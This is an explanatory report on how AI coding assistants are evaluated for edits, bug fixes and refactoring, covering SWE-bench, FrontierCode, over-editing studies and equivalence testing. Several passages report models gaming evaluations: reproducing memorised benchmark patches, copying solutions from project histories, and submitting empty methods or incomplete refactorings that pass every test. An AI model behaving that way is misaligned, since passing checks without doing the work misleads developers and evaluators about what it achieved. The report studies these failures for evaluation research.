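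A language model that analysed SAFEdit's failed edits found none where the main problem was damage to existing behaviour. It did find some among the single agent's failures in most languages. But the analysis covered only edits that failed the tests, so it would miss any that passed them but broke something they don't check.

The selection and cursor again made little difference. SAFEdit solved 70.5% of the English problems whether it saw both, only the selection, or neither.

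SAFEdit calls the model at least three times for each edit, and about five or six times when it retries. That is a long wait for a change to a few lines, though it may be worthwhile when good tests already exist.

### Cursor's benchmark of real sessions

Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, also uses short, vague requests but sets them in larger projects. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark's launch, the tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. The company traces finished code back to the request that produced it and uses the pair as a task. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the request names the wrong part of the program as the cause, to test whether the model detects the mistake.

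The research group Epoch AI describes the tasks as ambiguous and spread over several files, so the results are only indirect evidence about short edits, but they cover much newer models than EDIT-Bench does. The table shows the version 4.1 results that Cursor published on 1 December 2026. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and between its actions.

| Model | Score at lowest effort | Cost per task | Score at highest effort | Cost per task |
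|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5% | $1.26 | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 53.4% | $4.26 | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | $1.43 | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.8% | $0.44 | 54.4% | $8.63 |
| Grok 4.7 | 31.5% | $2.73 | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.8% | $0.08 | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0% | $0.98 | 40.9% | $7.60 |

More effort raised every model's score but often cost much more. Claude Fable 5.2 gained eight points while costing about 11 times as much and averaging 295 steps per task instead of 34. A developer who wants a three-line change is unlikely to wait for that many steps, so the scores at low effort may be more relevant to quick edits.

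Even the best model fails about a third of the tasks in Cursor's benchmark. Cursor keeps replacing the tasks with harder ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable, and the high failure rate doesn't mean that models have stopped improving. Version 3.0 contained edits, refactorings and bug fixes, and version 4.0 added longer jobs. Anthropic reported a score of 72.9% for Claude Fable 5 on an earlier version, while the newer Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% on the current one.

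Outsiders also have to take the results largely on trust, because Cursor collects the tasks, runs the tests in its own harness and develops some of the models it tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores on version 3 of 38.0% for Composer 1 and 61.3% for Composer 2. Cursor ran those tests on the same infrastructure it uses to train its models, which may favor them over other companies' models.

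## Do bug fixes work, and do they change more than they need to?

The line where a program crashes is often not the line that contains the mistake. Suppose a shop's program reads its prices from a file and adds up an order:

```python
def load_prices(path):
    prices = {}
    for line in open(path):
        name, price = line.split(",")
        prices[name] = float(price)
    return prices

def total(order, prices):
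    cost = 0
    for item, count in order.items():
        cost += prices[item] * count
    return cost
```

One line of the price file is `tea ,2.50`, with a stray space after the name. When a customer orders two teas, the program stops with this message:

```text
  File "shop.py", line 11, in total
    cost += prices[item] * count
KeyError: 'tea'
```

The message points to line 11, in `total`, but the mistake is in line 5, where `load_prices` stores the price under `'tea '`, with a trailing space, instead of `'tea'`.

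### Fixing it with one edit

The developer might select `total`, paste the error message and type "fix this". The model gets one attempt and can't see the price file, so it doesn't know about the stray space. A plausible answer is:

```diff
-        cost += prices[item] * count
+        cost += prices.get(item, 0) * count
```

With `get`, the program uses a price of 0 for any name it can't find. The error message disappears, but the program now charges nothing for the tea. The edit also affects orders unrelated to the bug. The program used to stop with an error when someone ordered a product the shop doesn't sell, and now it charges nothing.

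### Fixing it with an agent

An agent can investigate before it edits:

1. It reproduces the fault by running a short script that orders two teas.
2. It prints the stored names, sees `'tea '`, and traces the space back to `load_prices`.
3. It edits the line that stores the price.
4. It runs the script again, then the project's test suite.

```diff
-        prices[name] = float(price)
+        prices[name.strip()] = float(price)
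```

Two teas now cost 5.00, and an unknown product still causes an error.

The last step can catch only the errors that the tests check for. If the agent's test checks only that `total` finishes without an error, the `get` patch passes too. That patch would fail a test that checks for a result of 5.00. But a patch that tries `item + " "` whenever the first lookup fails would pass, even though it wouldn't work for a name followed by two spaces.

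### How SWE-bench Verified judges a fix

For two years, the standard test of bug fixing in whole repositories was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem comes from a resolved GitHub issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It never sees the tests, which are of two kinds:

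- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
- Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

The first kind checks that the patch makes the requested change, and the second that it preserves existing behaviour. Neither detects over-editing.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many vague issues and unfair tests. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of its problems, assigning three to each problem, and released the best 500 in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

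The top score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its results. Other companies kept reporting theirs, and by June Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 95.0%, according to Anthropic figures collected by R&D World (2026).

### Why OpenAI retired it

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

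| Main flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests too broad: they check for extra features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one problem with narrow tests, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that calls the function anything else fails. In a problem with broad tests, from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue describes one missing solution to an equation, but the tests cover all three issues that the human developer's patch fixed.

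The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The audit also began with problems that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that let wrong patches through.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The issues and patches are public, and companies train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

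OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one reference patch, including its line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another patch word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced a third patch after seeing part of the issue.

OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is unknown, but the later results suggest that it matters. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it failed about 25 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of these. For the rest, the model presumably remembered or guessed the hidden requirements, and neither is much evidence of its ability to fix an unfamiliar bug.

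### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks and 731 public problems. The top score on those problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the problems were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had identified 200 broken problems, and human engineers 249.

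This time, the audit did find lenient tests, which could let an incomplete fix pass. They were the flaw the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

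No single benchmark has replaced it. The launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include scores on DeepSWE and FrontierCode, which both set tasks in whole repositories. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for bug fixes.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1, all 150 tasks | FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 56.3% | 43.6% |
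| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 63.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 60.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 64.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 50.9% |

The leading models are too close to rank with confidence. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran DeepSWE itself, GPT-6 Astra scored 68% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%, the reverse of their order in OpenAI's results.

FrontierCode is the more relevant of the two here because it also grades the size of a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how Cognition built it with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A maintainer is a developer who decides which changes a project accepts. For each task, the maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a patch, meaning adding it to the project's main code. Besides running ordinary tests, the benchmark can check that:

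- the patch changes only permitted files and stays within a limit on changed lines
- any tests the agent wrote fail on the old code
- the code follows the project's conventions, as judged by a language model.

The second check catches tests that could never fail, but it would miss the weak test in the shop example. That test fails on the old code because of the `KeyError` and passes with the wrong patch.

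A patch that misses an essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets, so the percentages in the table are not the share of patches maintainers would merge.

Some of the essential requirements are strict. In one task, the agent has to add a `LOG_WARNING` function and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, but the patch failed because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would have affected only the first line.

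OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode with extra instructions similar to those it uses in Codex, including "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity." These instructions probably helped, because the benchmark penalizes large patches. Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

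For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

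The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the maximum and scales models' scores to it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, METR would count that as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower in maintainer review than on the tests.

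The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. The last two are mistakes that the tests missed. Code quality, which is partly a matter of taste, was the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

A human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, but the models had only one attempt. Even when METR counted any patch that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models scored about half as high as they did on the tests. But METR also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the patches look better than they were. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

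The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether particular patches were correct. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. The sample is also small, so one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

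### Measuring over-editing

METR recorded why maintainers rejected patches, but not how much unnecessary code the patches contained. To measure that, researchers need to know the smallest change that would have worked. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) created the bugs themselves, so they knew the smallest change that would fix each one.

The researchers took 400 short Python problems, with correct solutions and tests, from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A program then inserted one or two small faults into each solution, such as `<` changed to `<=`, a loop that runs once too often, or `min` in place of `max`. The researchers kept a problem only if the faulty code failed the tests. The smallest repair is to undo the inserted faults, which changes at most two lines.

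They measured edits in Python tokens, the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code. The distance *d* between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. If *C* is the faulty code, *G* the smallest repair and *M* the model's repair, the excess distance is:

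*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

An excess of 0 means the model's repair was as small as the known one. In the earlier age check, the faulty line `return age > 18` has four tokens. Changing `>` to `>=` replaces one of them, so *d*(*G*, *C*) = 1/4 = 0.25. If the model instead adds `if age == 18: return True` above the faulty line, the seven new tokens bring the total to 11, so *d*(*M*, *C*) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64 and *E* ≈ 0.39.

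The study's functions are longer, with a median of 102 tokens, and the median repair is a single token. At that length, an excess of 0.195 means the model replaced about 20 more tokens than it needed to.

The measure usually agrees with developers' judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs that all passed the tests. In about 95% of the pairs where a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess distance.

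### Which models over-edit?

Zhu and colleagues tested each model with two requests. The plain one was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows some of their 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Excess distance is averaged over the repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Pass@1, plain request | Excess, plain request | Pass@1, with added words | Excess, with added words |
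|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.3, high reasoning | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| Magistral Medium, reasoning | 76.8% | 0.224 | 72.8% | 0.207 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
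| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |
| Average of all 50 | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

With the plain request, GPT-5's excess change was about seven times that of Claude Opus 4.6. In one problem, changing a single line fixed an off-by-one error in a loop boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the input, converted data types and handled missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests.

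In the researchers' data, models that rewrote more code generally fixed fewer bugs. Across the 50 settings, the correlation between pass@1 and excess distance with the plain request is about −0.87. Rewriting more code may give a model more chances to break something, or the better models may be better at both fixing bugs and keeping edits small. The researchers present correctness and edit size as separate qualities, and GPT-5.5's results show that a high pass@1 can come with large edits.

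### What the extra code does

GPT-5.5 sorted 530 of the largest passing repairs, from five models, by what they changed. A repair could belong to several categories.

| Unneeded change | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Extra input checks and fallbacks | 64.2% |
| A new method of solving the task | 63.2% |
| Different outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| New features, such as extra plots | 23.6% |
| Backup data or resources | 3.2% |

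Different outputs are the most worrying category because they can break other code even though the tests pass. In one example, a function wrote records of processor use to a file, one per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also made the function write all the records as a single list. Any program that read the file line by line would stop working. The 34.7% is a rough figure because five models that labeled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category.

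Models fixed 87.4% of mistakes in selecting part of a list, but these bugs led to the largest edits, with an average excess of 0.353. The researchers suggest that such a bug makes the surrounding code look suspicious, so the model also adds protection against other problems.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

The added words reduced the excess distance in all 50 settings and raised pass@1 in 40 of them. On average, the excess fell by a third and pass@1 rose by 2.3 percentage points. Added cognitive complexity, which measures how much harder extra branches and nesting make the code to follow, fell by 26.6%.

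The plain request may exaggerate how much models over-edit in everyday use, because the words "fix and complete" could encourage a model to add code to a function that is already complete. A developer who types only "fix this" might get a smaller edit.

More specific wording can work even better. The researchers tried several versions with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Instruction | Pass@1 | Excess distance |
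|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The differences in pass@1 are too small to mean much with 400 problems, but edit size differs greatly. A developer could get the same effect on edit size by adding one sentence to a project's rule file.

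### Reasoning and model size

More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to smaller edits. With the plain request, more reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's excess distance from 0.151 to 0.114, increased GPT-5.4's from 0.327 to 0.395, and left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged. The study mostly compared little or no reasoning with the highest setting, so it doesn't show the effect of the settings in between.

Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models tested, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models fixed more bugs but didn't always make smaller edits. With the plain request, excess distance rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the largest. Small models can appear to make more precise edits than they do on this measure because it covers only successful repairs.

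### Training a model to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 4,100 faulty programs. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to copy the smallest repairs.
- Filtered fine-tuning: the model generates eight repairs for each program and learns from the three smallest that pass the tests.
- Preference training: the model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
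- Reinforcement learning: the model tries many repairs and receives a reward for each.

In reinforcement learning, a repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned 0.1 minus its excess, *E*. A passing repair therefore earned less than a failed one if *E* was above 0.3.

The researchers then tested the models on 20 kinds of fault that were not in the training data. They also used LiveCodeBench to check whether the training had harmed the models' general coding ability.

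| Training | Pass@1 | Excess distance | Change in LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning reached a pass@1 of 93.2% on the familiar kinds of fault, but the model had mostly learned to undo those particular faults. Reinforcement learning was the only method that produced small edits without making the model worse at other coding tasks.

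When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing the tests, its excess distance was 0.189, nearly four times as high as with the full reward. This may help explain why commercial models over-edit. If a company trains its model mainly to pass tests, the training doesn't reward keeping edits small.

The training also led to smaller edits on real bugs in another language, Java. The average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the share of bugs fixed stayed about the same (7.4% before and 7.0% after). This is modest evidence because so few bugs were fixed, but a model four times as large showed a similar pattern.

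### When a larger repair is better

A larger repair is sometimes justified, because the function may need the extra input checks or the model may have found a cleaner solution. One reviewer examined 100 repairs that passed the tests but had a high excess distance. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes that the measure wrongly penalized, and four were unclear.

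The share of good large repairs could be higher in real projects. Zhu and colleagues inserted small faults into otherwise correct code, so there was rarely anything else to improve. Real bugs can come from poor design. If the shop program read product names in five places, the best repair might be to write one function that removes stray spaces and use it in all five. An instruction to change at most three lines would rule that out, and might push the model towards the one-line `get` patch that charges nothing for the tea.

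A small edit can also be wrong, so size is only worth comparing between patches that fix the bug. Among those, a smaller edit is the better default because it is quicker to review. If the function also seems to need input checks, the model can suggest them separately for the developer to accept or reject.

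## Can an assistant refactor code without changing what it does?

A refactoring is correct only if the new code gives the same result as the old code for every input. Most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all, so developers rely on compilers, type checkers and tests, each of which can detect only some changes in behavior.

Suppose a shop takes 10% off its prices unless the caller specifies a different discount:

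```python
def final_price(price, discount=None):
    if discount is None:
        discount = 10
    return price - price * discount / 100
```

Asked to simplify this, a model might return:

```python
def final_price(price, discount=None):
    return price - price * (discount or 10) / 100
```

Both versions pass the project's two tests, which check that `final_price(100)` is 90 and `final_price(100, 25)` is 75. But the new version uses Python's `or`, which treats 0 like a missing value, so `final_price(100, 0)` now returns 90 instead of 100.

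| Check | What a pass establishes | The simplified function |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code is well formed and, in languages like Java, its names and types fit together | Passes |
| Type checker | The code handles the types of value it may receive | Passes, because 0 and 10 are both numbers |
| Tests | The results are right for the inputs somebody chose | Passes |
| Running both versions on many inputs | The results match for all the inputs tried | Fails if one of the discounts is 0 |

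A mathematical proof could cover every input, but no program can decide for every possible pair of programs whether they behave the same.

Refactoring must preserve side effects and their timing as well as return values. Inlining, for example, replaces a function call with the function's body. If `double(x)` returns `x + x`, inlining `double(next_ticket())` could give `next_ticket() + next_ticket()`, which takes two tickets instead of one. In Rust, inlining must also preserve when the program discards temporary values, according to *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026). The timing matters if, for example, discarding a value releases a lock that another part of the program is waiting for.

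### Running the old and new code side by side

Differential fuzzing generates a large number of inputs, runs both versions on each, and compares the results. It needs no existing tests, because the old code supplies the expected answers. If a refactoring changes the result for a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all miss the difference is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

With whole-number discounts from 0 to 100, *q* is 1/101. Three random tests would miss the mistake in `final_price` about 97% of the time, and 2,000 would almost certainly find it. If the generator also tried fractions such as 12.37, it might rarely produce exactly 0, so even many tests could miss the mistake.

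Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up solutions to 364 short Python problems. The researchers told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. After excluding results that didn't compile or took too long, the researchers had 3,538 refactorings. They ran each function on 2,000 inputs and each complete program on 1,000, and counted any mismatch as a change in behaviour.

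The share of refactorings that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, an open model from Mistral. Of the 933 refactorings that changed behaviour, 202 (about 22%) passed all the existing tests. The tests missed about the same share of these changes in a set of problems with 21 tests each as in a set with three tests each.

GPT-4o changed the code's behaviour less often when simplifying it than when optimizing it for speed. On the easiest problems, 9% of its simplifications changed behaviour, compared with 20% of its optimizations. Across all six models, the rate was about 26% for both tasks.

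These models are old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often current ones fail. The finding about tests is more likely to hold, but better models could make fewer mistakes overall and still make the ones that are hardest to catch.

*FrontierRefactor* (2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, could make existing code faster. Based on its figures, about 72% of 1,080 attempts passed its checks for unchanged behaviour, and only 42.5% of those that passed were measurably faster. Optimizing a codebase is harder than tidying a function, so the failure rate for everyday refactoring is probably lower.

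Even a large set of fixed checks can miss differences in behavior. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) asked agents to move whole projects to different technology, and recorded 130,118 checks from the original programs across 20 tasks. Of the migrations that agents completed, 26% passed every check. Six testing agents then had an hour each to look for remaining differences, and they found at least one difference in two-thirds of the migrations that had passed.

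Differential fuzzing has taken a lot of manual work to set up. *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a public tool that automates much of that work, which could make the technique practical for ordinary projects.

### Refactoring by fixed rules

Editors have older, rule-based refactoring commands, in which the developer chooses a named operation such as rename, extract, inline or move. The editor's refactoring engine parses the code into a syntax tree, checks a list of preconditions, and applies a fixed transformation. If a precondition fails, the engine blocks the change or shows a warning.

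Suppose a developer selects the first three lines inside this function and chooses "extract function":

```python
def print_receipt(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    print("Total:", total)
```

A typical engine would then:

1. Check that the selection contains whole statements and no `return` that would leave the original function.
2. Find the variables that the selection needs from outside. Here, `items` becomes a parameter.
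3. Find the variables that the selection sets and later code uses. Here, `total` becomes the return value.
4. Check that the name of the new function isn't already in use.
5. Move the lines and put a call in their place.

```python
def add_prices(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total

def print_receipt(items):
    total = add_prices(items)
    print("Total:", total)
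```

The engine moves the statements without rewriting them, so it would not introduce a mistake like `discount or 10`. The preconditions depend on the operation. Before a rename, for example, the engine checks that the new name won't hide another variable.

This protection is only as good as the engine's analysis of the code. A Python program can look up a function by a name stored as text, and the engine may miss that text when it renames the function. The engine also can't check programs outside the project that call the renamed function. Engines have bugs too, and *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) cites research on them.

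The larger limitation of a refactoring engine is the narrow range of changes it can make. It has no command for "make this easier to follow", and it can't identify which three lines are worth extracting. A model accepts either request and can restructure code in ways that nobody has written a rule for, but without a guarantee that the code will still do the same thing. In the "simplify this" request at Google, for example, the model's version of the loop searched for the wrong value.

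### Combining a model with an engine

Some tools use a model to suggest a refactoring and the engine to carry it out. *Together We Go Further* (2024) describes EM-Assist, which prompts a model to suggest which lines of a long method to extract. (A method is a function that belongs to a class, a unit that groups data with the code that uses it.) EM-Assist filters the suggestions by analysing the code, the developer picks one, and JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA performs it.

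A model's refactoring suggestions need filtering. In *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which methods in a set of Java classes belonged elsewhere. About 80% of its 2,016 suggestions were invalid. In 39% of them, the destination class didn't exist. In another 22%, the move was impossible, for instance because the method would lose access to code it needed. Most of the other invalid suggestions involved methods that couldn't sensibly move alone.

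Their tool, MM-Assist, uses IntelliJ's preconditions to remove invalid moves, and it uses embeddings to find suitable destinations. The researchers tested it on 210 moves that developers had made in open-source projects in 2024. The table shows how often the first three suggestions included the developers' choice of method and destination. Static methods can go in almost any class because, unlike instance methods, they don't work on a particular object.

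| Methods moved | Number | GPT-4o alone | MM-Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance methods in small classes | 38 | 58% | 80% |
| Instance methods in large classes | 70 | 8% | 36% |
| Static methods in small classes | 40 | 4% | 18% |
| Static methods in large classes | 62 | 1% | 15% |

The average over all 210 moves is about 34%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o alone, though the researchers emphasize the 80%. A suggestion that differs from the developers' choice may still be good, and it shouldn't break the program, because IntelliJ makes the move and updates the callers.

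*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to renaming. After a developer renames one item, the paper's tool, CoRenameAgent, proposes related renames, and IntelliJ performs those the developer approves. When GPT-4o-mini edited the code directly, between 45% and 92% of the files it changed no longer compiled, depending on the project. IntelliJ's renames caused no compilation errors.

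The test of which names to change used 1,573 recent renames by developers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, found 73% of them, but only 28% of its proposals matched the developers' renames. CoRenameAgent, running the older o4-mini, found 53%, and 45% of its proposals matched. CoRenameAgent had an advantage, though, because a simulated developer accepted or rejected each of its suggestions, while Codex got no feedback.

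The feedback also supplies information that the engine lacks. When developers of the data-processing project Apache Flink renamed "join hints" to "query hints", they did not rename the public method `getAllJoinHints`. IntelliJ could have renamed it and updated every call in the project, but outside programs that used the old name would have stopped working.

A model can also edit the code first. RefactoringMirror, described in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024), compares the model's version with the original and identifies the standard refactorings in it. IntelliJ then repeats those refactorings on the original code, and RefactoringMirror discards the unsafe changes. This limits the kinds of changes that can be made, since an engine can only repeat operations it supports and would have no standard operation for a new algorithm, for example.

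### SWE-Refactor

Many studies of refactoring with language models don't report how often the result is correct. The review *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026) found such figures in only some of the work on moving methods. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark that checks correctness automatically. It was built from 1,099 refactorings by developers of 18 Java projects.

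Developers often refactor while fixing a bug or adding a feature, so the researchers had to find changes that did nothing else:

1. RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the syntax trees of two versions and names the refactorings between them, searched the projects' histories.
2. PurityChecker, an extension of it, removed refactorings mixed with other changes.
3. The researchers compiled each remaining version, ran its tests, and dropped cases where no test ran the refactored code.
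4. They read 200 of the refactorings and found no unrelated changes or changes in behaviour.

A simple task is to extract, inline or move a method, and a compound task combines two operations. The model succeeds if the project compiles, the tests pass, and RefactoringMiner detects the requested refactoring.

That last check matters because a model can pass the tests without doing the job. Of GPT-4o-mini's 537 answers that compiled and passed, 99 didn't contain the requested refactoring. When several agents worked together, some of their failures were empty methods that passed every test.

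| Refactoring | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 441 | 68% | 59% |
| Inline | 71 | 70% | 75% |
| Move | 410 | 19% | 22% |
| Extract and move | 142 | 21% | 23% |
| Move and rename | 21 | 0% | 5% |
| Move and inline | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,099 | 42% | 40% |

Moving a method was about as hard for these models as extracting and moving one, so the main difficulty may have been working across files rather than combining two steps.

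OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.1-Codex, did much better. It solved 151 of a sample of 200 tasks (75.5%), including 82.6% of the simple ones but only 13 of the 33 compound ones (39.4%). With so few compound tasks, the true rate could be between about 25% and 56%. Codex also had access to the whole repository, whereas the other models worked from a prompt, so the model alone may not explain the improvement.

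Most of Codex's failures were refactorings that were incomplete or different from what the developer asked for. Incompleteness was also the main problem in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of larger refactorings. A program may still behave as before after either kind of failure, so the 75.5% doesn't measure how often Codex preserved behaviour.

There don't seem to be any published SWE-Refactor scores for the leading models of late 2026. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) gives preliminary results for part of the benchmark. MiniMax M3, a newer model than GPT-5.1-Codex, solved 51 of 177 tasks (29%). The older GPT-5 mini improved from 20% to 85% when it received compiler errors and could try again, although the higher figure comes from only 33 tasks. If larger tests confirm that result, letting a model compile its code may matter more than using a newer model.

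### Cleaner code, uncertain behaviour

A developer who asks an assistant to "clean this up" doesn't name a specific refactoring operation, so researchers need another way to judge the result. Many count code smells, features such as very long methods or duplicated code that suggest a design problem but aren't bugs themselves.

*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tests a system that finds code smells with PMD, a rule-based checker, and prompts a model to remove them. The system then counts the smells again and looks for signs that the edit changed too much. Three models each refactored the same 450 files from 15 Java projects.

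| Model | Reduction in smells | Files that kept their public method signatures | Files that passed a combined structural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 93.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.8% | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% | 94.2% | 90.0% |

A signature is a method's name and the types of value it accepts. Other code depends on public signatures, so changing one can break callers. But the structural checks only compared the text of the two versions. The researchers didn't compile the results or run any tests, so a file that passed might still not work. On this evidence, the models can produce code that passes a smell detector, but it isn't clear whether they preserve behaviour.

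Another check tested whether each file kept its assertions, which are statements that stop a program when something is wrong. Each of the three models passed on exactly 257 of the 450 files (57.1%). Such different models are unlikely to have deleted assertions equally often, so the identical scores may come from REFINE or from the check itself. The combined check has a higher pass rate, so it evidently does not cover assertions.

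Removing code smells didn't always make the code simpler. Only Gemini significantly reduced cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, and it also deleted the most methods. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the most new methods, and GPT-5.5 made the smallest edits.

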